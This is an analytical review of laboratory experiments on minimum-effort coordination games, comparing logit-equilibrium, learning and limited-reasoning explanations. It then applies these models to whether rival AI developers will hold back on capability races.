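Many experiments have found that larger groups coordinate less well. Knez and Camerer (1994), in *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory*, studied groups of two, three and six. Groups seldom reached the best equilibrium, and coordination worsened steadily with group size. Goeree and Holt note that the largest decline was from two players to three. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, compared groups of three and six over ten rounds and found that the smaller groups coordinated better.

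Knez and Camerer also merged pairs of existing groups, and report that this "always hurt". Some of the harm would occur even if nobody changed their effort. If two groups have minimums of 5 and 2, the merged group has a minimum of 2, so the members of the better group immediately earn less. Only a fall below the lower of the two old minimums would show that people had become more cautious.

Knez and Camerer think the third player matters because of beliefs. Two players only have to consider what each believes about the other, but with three, each must also consider what the other two believe about one another. Goeree and Holt's explanation is that the third player pushed nc above the threshold of 1. Knez and Camerer set c at 1/2, so nc was exactly 1 for pairs and 1.5 for groups of three. This explanation implies that three players should do well when c is low enough. Goeree and Holt's own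 groups of three did reach the highest effort at c = 1/10, so a third player does not by itself prevent coordination on high effort.

Goeree and Holt tested pairs at effort costs of 1/4 and 3/4, and groups of three at 1/10 and 1/2. The three-player sessions confirm that cost matters in a slightly larger group, but they don't isolate the effect of size because the two group sizes never faced the same cost.

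Comparisons at c = 1/2 vary only group size, but every group larger than a pair is then above the threshold, so they can't separate the effect of a larger group from the effect of a larger nc. A better test would compare small and large groups at a cost below 1/n for every group, for example 1/20 for groups of two, five and fifteen. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

The closest test is treatment B of the 1990 experiment, in which effort was free, so nc was zero, and groups of 14 to 16 moved to the highest effort, 7. But the players made too few errors for the logit model to explain easily. Suppose 96 per cent of players choose 7. In a group of fifteen, there is then a 56 per cent chance that a player's fourteen partners all choose 7, so choosing 7 instead of 6 earns an average of 11.3 cents more. With μ at 7.4 cents, players would choose 7 only 4.6 times as often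 as 6, so at most 82 per cent would choose 7. As that share falls, the incentive to choose 7 weakens further. Players may have chosen 7 because it was safe, without estimating what the others would do. Logit errors depend only on average losses, so the model gives no extra weight to a choice that is safe whatever the others do.

The missing test would also say less about the threshold than one might expect, unless the stakes were high. Solving the logit equation for Goeree and Holt's payoffs, with μ = 7.4 and c = 1/20, gives these averages:

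| Group size n | Critical product nc | Predicted average effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 159 |
| 5 | 0.25 | about 148 |
| 15 | 0.75 | about 139 |

Random choice would give 140. At ordinary laboratory stakes, the model therefore predicts that the largest group will do no better than people choosing at random, even though the potential favours the highest effort. If all payoffs were ten times as large and μ stayed at 7.4 cents, the prediction for fifteen players would rise to about 157. Crawford's model gives no reason to expect this rise, unless larger payoffs made people start higher or agree sooner. An experiment with large groups, a low effort cost and high stakes would distinguish between the two explanations much better than another comparison at c = 1/2.

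### Larger groups that reach high effort

Some larger groups have coordinated well even above the threshold. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) ran the standard game in Copenhagen and found that groups of six frequently coordinated on the highest effort. Groups with more Danes had higher minimum efforts. After comparing their results with experiments that used the same design in other countries, they concluded that the earlier failures were due in good part to who the subjects were.

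A later experiment at the same university had very different results. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe's *Online Appendix for “Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run?”* describes 78 groups of four who played in 2013. In the last round, 55 groups had a minimum effort of 1, the lowest possible, and only seven had a minimum of 7.

Size and cost can't explain the contrast. Gärtner and colleagues set c at 2/3 and report that Engelmann and Normann set it at 1/2. Under the condition pⁿ⁻¹ > c, a member of a group of six at c = 1/2 should choose high effort if each of the others is more than 87 per cent likely to do so, and the threshold is also 87 per cent for a group of four at c = 2/3. The critical product was 3 for the groups of six and 2.7 for the groups of four, so if anything the groups of four had a slight advantage. The contrast may be partly due to the small number of groups, since Engelmann and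 Normann had only four to eight in each treatment.

In experiments, large groups have also reached high effort when they grew slowly from a small group and the newcomers knew its history.

### Stakes and the number of rounds

Gärtner and colleagues tested whether larger stakes or longer play help groups coordinate. Groups played for ten or fifty rounds, and the stakes per round were five times as large in some treatments as in others.

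| Rounds | Stakes | Groups | Average minimum in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | low | 17 | 1.88 |
| 10 | high | 21 | 2.10 |
| 50 | low | 19 | 2.16 |
| 50 | high | 21 | 2.24 |

Neither change had much effect. If the noise parameter μ is a fixed sum of money, multiplying the stakes by five has the same effect as dividing μ by five. Since nc was well above 1, the logit model would then predict lower effort at high stakes, but the minimum effort didn't fall.

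But the average minimum is a poor measure for this purpose. If four people chose at random from seven efforts, it would be 1.95, so it had little room to fall. The distribution of minimums is more informative. Random choice would give a minimum of 1 in 46 per cent of groups and 7 in almost none, but in the experiment 71 per cent of groups ended at 1 and 9 per cent at 7. Groups settling at different levels would produce this pattern, unlike a lasting spread of independent errors.

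In theory, longer play should have helped. In a group that has started at effort 1, a player can match the minimum from then on, or first try 7 for two rounds in the hope that the others will do the same. A failed attempt loses the same amount however long the game lasts, but a successful one brings gains in every remaining round. With c = 2/3, the reasoning of Gärtner and colleagues implies that the attempt is worthwhile in a ten-round game if each of the others is at least 68 per cent likely to make it too. In a fifty-round game, 42 per cent is enough. These thresholds do not depend on the size of the stakes.

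An older experiment, published by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart in 1998, did find a large effect of this kind. Groups of eight in Karlsruhe played with c = 1/2 and efforts from 1 to 9. Gärtner and colleagues give the groups' average minimum efforts as 2.32 with ten rounds, 4.84 with thirty and 6.72 with ninety. With nc = 4, neither the logit model nor Crawford's downward drift predicts this rise.

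Berninghaus and Ehrhart had only six groups for each length of play, and they lowered the stakes per round as they added rounds. The Copenhagen experiment varied the number of rounds and the stakes per round separately. It had enough groups for at least a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Karlsruhe between ten and thirty rounds, but it found almost no effect. But the designs differed in other ways too. In Karlsruhe, each player's previous choice was the default, and players could revise a choice as often as they liked before a round ended, whereas in Copenhagen there was no default and players could revise only once. These differences make it hard to tell why the results on longer play conflict, which illustrates Devetag and Ortmann's complaint that few experimenters in this field have heeded the advice not to change too many things at once.

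Whether attempts to lead succeeded may explain some of the difference. *Leading to Efficient Coordination* (Feri, Gantner and colleagues, 2022) analysed repeated games in which many players systematically chose efforts above the minimum they expected from the others. Whether groups moved to a better equilibrium depended on the cost of effort and on what players could observe. Some players in Copenhagen also tried to raise the minimum, but most soon gave up. Very few chose an effort below the previous minimum, so groups failed mainly because they started low and never recovered.

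## Errors, learning or limited reasoning: which explanation fits?

Players can also end up at low effort without making errors or learning anything, if they reason only a step or two about what the others will do. In both a Nash equilibrium and a logit equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about how the others will choose. This is a strong assumption for students playing a game for the first time, who have no earlier results to learn from.

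### Thinking a step or two ahead

Level-k models assume an imagined "level 0" player who picks at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy models, each player instead makes the best reply to a mixture of all the lower levels. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008) report that most people in such studies seem to be at level 1 or 2. Much of the evidence comes from guessing games that Rosemarie Nagel ran in the 1990s, where choices bunched at the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning produce.

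Suppose each of n players chooses high or low effort, and a level-1 player expects each of the others to choose high effort with probability one half. All n − 1 of them do so with probability 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, so she chooses high effort only if 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than c. Potential favours high effort when c is below 1/n:

| Group size n | Level-1 player chooses high effort if c is below | Potential favours high effort if c is below |
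|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 0.07 |

Higher levels do whatever level 1 does, because a player who is certain that the others will choose high effort does best by choosing it too, and likewise for low effort. The thresholds are the same in a cognitive hierarchy model, but in that model some players actually choose at random, and a larger group is more likely to include one who chooses low effort. If one player in five picks at random and the rest choose high effort, everybody in a group of four chooses high effort 66 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in a group of fifteen.

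Limited reasoning therefore also predicts lower effort when groups are larger and when effort costs more. Finding both effects in the laboratory does not show that logit equilibrium, rather than limited reasoning, explains them.

Knez and Camerer give another explanation, that a third player makes everyone consider what the other two believe about each other. Level-k players never do this, since a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1. The finding that coordination worsens most when a group grows from two players to three fits their explanation, but it also fits both columns of thresholds in the table, which fall most at that point.

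### First choices

Costa-Gomes and colleagues object that logit equilibrium requires even more of players than Nash equilibrium does. Players would have to allow for everybody's errors and find a pattern of errors that, when everyone expects it, leads them to make those same errors. The objection matters less for experienced players, who might reach the equilibrium by trial and error. Goeree and Holt themselves suggested using logit equilibrium only once play has settled. For first choices they proposed "noisy introspection", in which players reason about one another's reasoning but become less certain with every step.

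Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested the models on first choices in five of the games that Van Huyck and his co-authors ran, three minimum-effort games and two median-effort games. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models usually fit better than logit equilibrium or noisy introspection. But a cruder rule, which assumes that everyone aims for the highest effort with some random error, usually fit these games even better.

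Level-k reasoning has trouble explaining choices in the large groups. A level-1 player who expects fourteen others to pick independently at random from seven efforts should choose 1, and so should all higher levels, but the students began with an average of 5.2. The models fit better when Costa-Gomes and colleagues assumed that players treat all the others as one person making a single random choice. The lowest effort among the others is then at least 4 with probability 4/7, so a level-1 player chooses 4 at c = 1/2.

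But under this assumption, a level-1 player chooses 4 in both a pair and a group of fifteen. The better-fitting version of limited reasoning therefore predicts that group size does not affect first choices. If that version is right, larger groups do worse because of what happens after the first round.

Effort cost is also a problem for the level-k explanation. In Goeree and Holt's pairs, a level-1 player should start at 155 when the effort cost c is 1/4 and at 125 when it is 3/4, but first choices looked random at both costs. Cost did affect choices in their one-shot games, so the evidence is mixed.

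Limited reasoning is perhaps best seen as an account of where play starts, which Crawford's learning model has to estimate from the data. The three accounts differ more clearly in what they predict for other comparisons:

| Comparison | Logit equilibrium | Crawford's learning model | Limited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game after different histories | same efforts, if effort is continuous | different efforts can last | no forecast for experienced players |
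| Larger penalties, same best replies | fewer errors | no difference | no difference, unless players also make errors |
| Very long play | efforts stay spread out | everyone settles on one effort | no forecast |

### The same game after different histories

The logit equilibrium of a single round is the same for the fixed and changing pairs in the 1990 experiment, though they behaved very differently. It leaves out a player's chance to influence a partner's next choice.

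Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested the role of history more directly. Hysteresis means that the state of a system depends on how it got there as well as on present conditions. Romero put 128 students at Purdue University into 32 fixed groups of four, who chose between a high and a low effort for 60 rounds. In half of the groups the effort cost rose gradually from just below 0 to just above 1 and then fell back. In the other half it began high, fell and rose again. All groups therefore faced c = 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time:

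| Order of costs | When c was 0.5 | Groups in which everyone chose high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | rising, rounds 16–18 | 85% |
| Low, high, low | falling, rounds 45–47 | 56% |
| High, low, high | falling, rounds 19–21 | 13% |
| High, low, high | rising, rounds 45–47 | 69% |

Results at the same effort cost differed greatly depending on the costs that came before. A period of low effort costs helped even after it ended, since groups that had mostly failed at c = 0.5 mostly succeeded when that cost returned.

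This doesn't refute logit equilibrium, though, because Romero derived the prediction from it. With only two effort levels, a group may stay at the high or the low solution as the effort cost c changes, until that solution disappears. With four players, efforts one unit apart, a = 1 and μ = 0.1, both solutions exist for c between about 0.10 and 0.57. So when c reaches 0.5, a group that started at a low cost can still be at the high solution, while one that started at a high cost can still be at the low solution.

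Logit errors explain the choices at very high costs less well. At c = 0.99, 42 of the 64 students in the low-high-low groups still chose high effort. They could gain about 4 cents compared with choosing low effort, but would lose more than $4 if anyone else in the group chose low effort. A high-effort logit solution exists at that cost only if μ is below about half a cent, which means almost no errors. Lock-in is a more natural explanation. Behavior at c = 0.5 supports the same conclusion. When the cost first rose to that level, members of the groups that failed chose low effort 23 times out of 28, so the failures were not due to one careless member in each group.

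A finer range of efforts is a harder test for logit equilibrium, because the model has only one solution when effort is continuous. Feri and colleagues let 62 fixed groups of four choose any whole number from 110 to 170 and changed the cost every ten rounds. Half of the groups began at c = 0.5. Near the end of those rounds, their average minimum was 140 if they could see everybody's past efforts and 133 if they saw only the minimum. The cost then fell to 0.1 for ten rounds before returning to 0.5, and near the end of this second block at 0.5 the averages were 151 and 154.

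The continuous logit model predicts that these groups would return to their earlier efforts once effort became costly again. Some of the increase may reflect longer play, since no group stayed at c = 0.5 for all thirty rounds. But the small drop in effort is hard to reconcile with an equilibrium that depends only on payoffs and a constant μ.

### Changing the penalty but not the best reply

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published an experiment in 2001 that tests whether players respond to the size of their losses. They used a two-player stag hunt, in which each player chooses "stag" or the safer "hare". The smallest minimum-effort game is a stag hunt in which hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does.

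In all three of their games, stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 80 per cent likely to choose it. The games differ in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. The percentages below come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which combined data from eight stag-hunt experiments with 970 subjects. The figures for the smallest penalty include a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

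| | Small penalty | Medium penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both choose stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Payoff if both choose hare | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Payoff for hare against stag | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| Payoff for stag against hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players choosing stag, round 1 | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Players choosing stag, round 8 | 71% | 55% | 31% |

If p is the probability that the partner chooses stag, then stag pays 15(p − 0.8) more than hare in the first game, 25(p − 0.8) more in the second and 50(p − 0.8) more in the third. Players who always make the best reply to their beliefs would have no reason to behave differently between the games unless their beliefs differed. By contrast, logit equilibrium with μ at 7.5 predicts that 25 per cent of players choose stag in the first game, 8 per cent in the second and 0.5 per cent in the third.

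Logit equilibrium predicts the right order, but the observed percentages are far higher than it predicts. Eight rounds is early in a 75-round experiment, and most players had begun with stag. The results fit noisy learning better because players were moving away from stag, and they moved faster when playing it lowered their payoffs more.

However, the test does not isolate the effect of errors. When all players switch from hare to stag, each gains 33 units in the small-penalty game but only 5 in the large-penalty game. Players in the small-penalty game may have tried harder to reach the better equilibrium because they had more to gain from it.

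Dal Bó and colleagues kept this gain fixed at 30 points in a new experiment at Brown University. Students played sixteen stag hunts in each of fifteen rounds and never met the same partner twice. To compare the games, the researchers used the basin of attraction of stag, which is the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing. In the smallest minimum-effort game, the basin is 1 − c. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is above one half.

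Across all the experiments, players chose stag more often when its basin was larger. But risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most players to choose it. Four of the new games show that the size of the penalties matters as well:

| Basin of stag | Loss from choosing hare when the partner chooses stag | Loss from choosing stag when the partner chooses hare | Players choosing stag, round 15 |
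|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 25 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.56 | 25 | 20 | 84% |
| 0.57 | 65 | 50 | 57% |

In the first two games, hare is the better choice against a partner who picks at random, so logit errors should make stag more common when penalties are small, and it was. In the last two, stag is the better choice against such a partner, so logit errors should make stag more common when penalties are large, but it was less common. Students seem to have given extra weight to the loss from choosing stag alone, which was 20 points in the two games where stag was more common and 50 in the other two.

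Ordinary risk aversion probably doesn't explain this. Some sessions paid students in chances of winning a fixed prize, which is meant to make them neutral towards risk, and these students made much the same choices as the others. But the table covers only four sessions, and chance had a large influence. In the last game, one session ended with more than 90 per cent choosing stag and another with less than 20 per cent.

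Payoffs alone cannot easily explain two further results. At a basin of 0.2, players chose stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more times. Students also chose stag more often when they played a single game than when the same game was one of sixteen on the screen. A logit model could fit the second result only with a different μ for each setting.

### Beliefs and leadership

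Most experiments record only what players do, which makes it hard to tell an error from a sensible response to a mistaken belief. In every round, Feri and colleagues asked their 248 subjects to predict the lowest effort among the other three players, and paid them for accuracy. On average, these predictions were within about three points of the actual lowest effort.

In the first five rounds, efforts exceeded beliefs by an average of 6 to 10 points, depending on the treatment, and the excess was statistically significant in 28 of the 30 rounds. Feri and colleagues interpret this as leadership, in which players give up money now to encourage the others to do more later. The excess was larger among players who trusted strangers and among those who did well on a short reasoning test.

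Some of the excess could have other causes. At c = 0.1, a player who is unsure about the others should aim well above the minimum she expects, because wasted effort costs little. Errors could also contribute, since random choices from 110 to 170 average 140, which is above what pessimistic players expected. But the excess was also large at c = 0.5, where uncertainty gives much less reason to aim high. By one of the two tests, the excess was significant in every round except the last, when players could no longer influence later rounds. Payoff-based errors would have continued in the last round.

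Leadership is a problem for both noisy-choice models. The logit model treats deliberate sacrifices as errors, and Crawford's model assumes that players ignore their own influence on the minimum. In both models, one player's unusually high effort cannot raise the minimum that the others see, but in real groups it sometimes encourages the others to follow.

### Group identity

Chen and Chen changed players' motives instead in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*. Their 216 subjects played 50 rounds in changing pairs at c = 0.75, the high cost in Goeree and Holt's experiment. Some were randomly assigned to a "red" or "green" group. In the enhanced treatments, group members first discussed by online chat which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures.

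Colours alone had no significant effect. But students who had solved the problem together and then played only with members of their own group chose efforts 24 points higher than control subjects, and effort moved towards the maximum in all three of these sessions. The treatments barely differed in the first round, so the effect built up with experience.

Chen and Chen explain the result by supposing that players give some weight α to their partner's payoff and 1 − α to their own. The cost that matters is then c(1 − α), and the threshold becomes

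nc(1 − α) = 1

For pairs at c = 0.75, the highest effort maximises the potential if α is above 1/3. The logit formula is unchanged but now applies to different payoffs. A change in motives can therefore offset the effect of a larger group or costlier effort.

The estimates of α call for some caution because Chen and Chen derived them from the same choices that α is meant to explain. The average was 0.83 in the sessions with the strongest group identity, but the estimate was 0.87 in one control session, whose members had no group. In this model, a session that happens to reach high effort gets a high estimate of altruism, whatever its members feel about one another.

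The treatment also changed how often the same students met. Students matched within their group had five possible partners, compared with eleven in the control sessions. More frequent meetings can't be the whole explanation, because students given only a coloured label also had five partners and chose efforts about 15 points lower than those who had solved the problem together.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

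The error and learning accounts are compatible in that group size and effort cost can determine which way efforts tend to move, while a group's history determines where it starts and how far it gets before its members agree. Chen and Chen's learning model combines the two accounts. Players form beliefs from past rounds, giving recent ones more weight, and respond to those beliefs with logit errors. Limited reasoning can help explain the first choices, though not very accurately.

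This combination is consistent with either noise that lasts, as in the logit model, or noise that fades, as in Crawford's. The evidence favours Crawford's model for fixed groups, where lock-in is common and history has lasting effects. The evidence for logit equilibrium is stronger when partners change, as in Goeree and Holt's experiment, although their sessions differed from one another more than we would expect from independent errors.

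An experiment with changing pairs, c = 1/2 and a fine range of efforts could decide between logit equilibrium and Crawford's model. Changing partners would remove most of the reason to lead. Half of the sessions would start at a low cost and half at a high one, and all would then play at c = 1/2 for perhaps a hundred rounds. Logit equilibrium predicts that both sets of sessions end up with the same spread of efforts around the middle of the range, and that the spread narrows if the stakes are ten times as large. Crawford's model predicts no drift at this cost, so efforts in the two sets should remain different, and the stakes should have no direct effect.

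To test limited reasoning, the students would first make a single choice in groups of two, three or fifteen, without learning the result. On a range from 110 to 170, level-1 players who treat the others as independent should choose 140 in a pair, about 128 in a group of three and about 113 in a group of fifteen. Those who treat the others as one person should choose 140 in all three group sizes.

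## What the models imply for restraint by many AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI can hold back by training new models more slowly or doing more safety work, but each has less reason to do so if it expects its rivals to press ahead. A minimum-effort game is one way to describe this problem. Effort is a developer's restraint, and the group's result depends on the least careful developer. In this game, a is what each developer gains when the least careful one holds back by another unit, for example because a disaster that would ruin the whole industry becomes less likely. Each developer gives up b for each unit of its own restraint, such as sales or a technical lead.

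### When the potential favours restraint

Since c = b/a, the critical product nc is below 1, and the potential favours full restraint, only if

a/b > n

The benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost with two developers, five times with five, and ten times with ten. Joint restraint benefits every developer whenever a/b is above 1, but the potential is highest without restraint until a/b exceeds the number of developers.

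Suppose a unit of restraint costs a developer $100 million and is worth $400 million to each developer once all have matched it. If five developers each add a unit, each ends up $300 million better off. But if they move one at a time, each of the first four loses $100 million by its own move and the last gains $300 million, so the potential falls by $100 million. With three developers, it rises by $100 million.

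This condition is an inference from a game with identical players, linear payoffs, simultaneous choices and no communication. Nobody has tested it on companies or states.

Developers differ in their costs and benefits from restraint. Dividing each developer's payoff by its own benefit from joint restraint leaves its best replies unchanged. After this rescaling, the potential favors restraint if the developers' effort costs add up to less than 1. Three developers with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 have a total of 1.1, so one developer with a high effort cost is enough to make the potential no longer favor restraint, even though each of the three would gain by matching the others. Lowering the third developer's cost to 0.6 would bring the total down to 0.9.

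Laboratory estimates of the noise parameter μ cannot be applied to companies or states. Goeree and Holt's estimate of 7.4 cents describes students playing for about a dollar a round. If noise were a fixed sum of money, companies with billions at stake would make almost no errors. Noise may instead grow with the stakes, but nobody has measured how fast. The condition on a/b does not depend on μ, but how strongly developers respond to it does.

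### Does the least careful developer decide the outcome?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins, so cutting corners makes a team more likely to win. The chance of a disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. It is 0 if the winner took every precaution and 1 if it took none.

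If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team's safety in equilibrium is

safety = m/(e × n), or 1 if this is greater than 1

Here m is the range of capabilities, which is large when skill matters more than cutting corners, and e is the teams' enmity, which is 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and his co-authors write μ for m, but it is unrelated to noise.) When m and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten.

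Group size matters in much the same way as in the minimum-effort game. Each team has a 1/n chance of winning, so its own safety affects the result only with that probability, just as a player's extra effort helps only in the 1/n of cases when that player's effort is the lowest. But the teams in this race make no errors. Adding teams changes the equilibrium itself, so standard theory is enough to explain why more teams mean more danger.

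However, more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. With m = 4 and e = 1/2, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to the minimum-effort game. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and the capability of the more advanced firm determines the risk to both. If restraint means staying below a dangerous level of capability, the less restrained firm sets the risk. But a reckless firm that is far behind adds no risk until it catches up.

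If the risks from different developers add up, average restraint may matter more than the minimum. For each unit of its own restraint, a developer then gains a/n for certain and gives up b, so restraint benefits it only if a/b is greater than n. This is the same condition as before, but here it doesn't depend on trust or errors, because a developer with a lower ratio would not hold back even if it were certain that all the others would. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes countries in this way, as benefiting when others restrict dangerous AI but preferring to keep their own advantages.

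If anyone can use a piece of safety research, one developer's discovery may be enough for everybody. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, where errors in players' choices do less harm and can even help.

### Does breaking ranks pay?

In the minimum-effort game, a developer that drops its restraint by a unit while the others hold back loses a − b. Many people who write about AI races expect it to gain instead, by taking customers or a lead from its rivals. Let h be the extra gain of a developer that is the only one to break ranks. Full restraint is then an equilibrium only if

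a − b > h

If h is larger than this, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would abandon restraint even if it fully trusted the others, so reducing errors or doubt would not help. If h is smaller, restraint can last, but the potential favours it only if (a − h)/b is greater than n. In the earlier example, where a is $400 million and b is $100 million, restraint would still be an equilibrium if h were $150 million, but the largest group in which the potential favours it would fall from three developers to two.

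Fudenberg and Koh calculate when two profit-seeking firms would hold back. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve, but more slowly than the firms can develop. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. The firms can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace themselves by staying at the threshold. Suppose that a firm's racing raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the risk above the threshold is constant:

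| Yearly risk of disaster | What can last in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | racing |
| 5% to 10% | either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. Below it, they have no shared interest in restraint, unless they also care about harm to others. The upper limit is the extra profit growth that a firm gets from racing against a rival that races anyway. Between the limits, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Here their problem resembles the minimum-effort game, and doubts about the rival matter most. The model has only two firms, so we can't use it to work out how the limits change with group size.

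*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) leaves open what kind of game AI developers are playing. It defines a collective action problem as one in which all would do better by cooperating but each thinks it better to defect, given what it expects the others to do. This is looser than an older definition, which required defection to be better whatever the others did. It covers both the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunts such as the minimum-effort game, when players expect little effort from each other. Askell and her co-authors consider stag hunts easier to solve, and suggest that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like one, because companies can build trust and retaliate. Models of one-shot games therefore probably overstate the problem.

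*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) surveyed papers on this theme. Most authors accepted that competition undermines safety precautions. They differed mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

### Turns, talk and observation

The minimum-effort game also assumes that everyone chooses at the same time. If developers chose one after another in public, the last one would gain a − b by matching the full restraint of the others. The developer before that could count on this, and so on back to the first. If no one made errors, everyone would hold back fully in a group of any size.

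When developers can make errors, choosing one after another helps the later movers more than the first. The first still has to rely on all the others, as it would if they all chose at once. The last avoids this risk because it can see what the others have done.

In practice, developers can revise their choices as they learn about one another, so the speed of learning matters. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which a rival can't see that a firm has sped up. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 30 per cent a year, a yearly risk of 6 per cent can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about ten and a half months. At a risk of 8 per cent, the lag can be up to three and a half years.

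Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about openness. With two teams and m and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when everyone's capability becomes public. Teams in their model choose only once, and a team that learns its rival is close in capability has more reason to cut corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see and respond to what their rival has done. Revealing developers' conduct may therefore be better than revealing their capabilities, though the same data will often reveal both.

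### Noise in models and experiments of AI races

No published study seems to have applied quantal response equilibrium to AI developers. The closest is a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which teams develop AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe teams are s times as fast as safe ones but may have a setback and lose everything. Teams tend to copy more successful ones, with a probability given by the logit formula. As in the biological model of Li and colleagues, the formula determines whom a team copies, not how it responds to its own expected payoff.

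If the prize is near and large, teams are better off when all are safe, provided the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. But with two teams, imitation favours safety only if that probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where teams would prefer joint safety but imitation leads them towards unsafe development.

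Han and colleagues found that this zone grows with the number of teams. If we extend their two-team calculation, the zone's upper limit rises to 94 per cent with five teams and 98 per cent with ten. A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team, which then wins. The reasoning is similar to that behind the minimum-effort game, but noise does not drive the effect here, because the limits are the same however strongly teams favour successful models.

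Noise might matter more in the race that Fudenberg and Koh describe. In one of their examples, a leading firm that slows down for a while, even though its rival never will, gets a payoff only about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced at once. The firms in their model make no errors, but a firm that made logit errors would often slow down by mistake unless the noise were very small.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a race game in pairs. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in every round, but the more often a winner had chosen it, the more likely they were to lose everything, up to a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent, contrary to the preregistered prediction.

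Behaviour depended more on the course of the race. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. An evolutionary model fitted these choices best with selection 200 times weaker than in the researchers' reference case, meaning much noisier choices. This supports the view that people in a race choose imperfectly, but the experiment tested only pairs. Its payoffs also differ from the minimum-effort game's, since an unsafe choice pays more in each round whatever the opponent does.

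Other researchers have put language models in the players' place. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the same race to as many as five players. These are the shares of unsafe choices for two models:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing this to group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed. When they tested how well one small model understood the game, it recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

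Language models have also played the minimum-effort game itself, and they choose efficient efforts more consistently than people do, according to *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025). *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a harder version with ten players, in which each player receives twice the lowest effort minus their own effort. With c at 1/2, the critical product is 5, so the potential favours the lowest effort.

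In other coordination games, language models also do worse in larger groups. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model often coordinate well in pairs without communicating, but much less reliably in teams. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that larger groups did worse in a game where groups receive only collective feedback on their guesses, and that the decline was often steeper for language models than for people. Some people, but none of the models, kept the same guess throughout, which left fewer players who had to adjust to one another.

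These results concern language models as players. They tell us little about the companies that build them, whose decisions involve boards, investors and governments.

### What developers did in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, but noted that other forces still favored speed.

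Earlier policies had made restraint depend on competitors. In February 2026, Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's policy also accounts for competition in a way that makes the company more willing to release dangerous capabilities.

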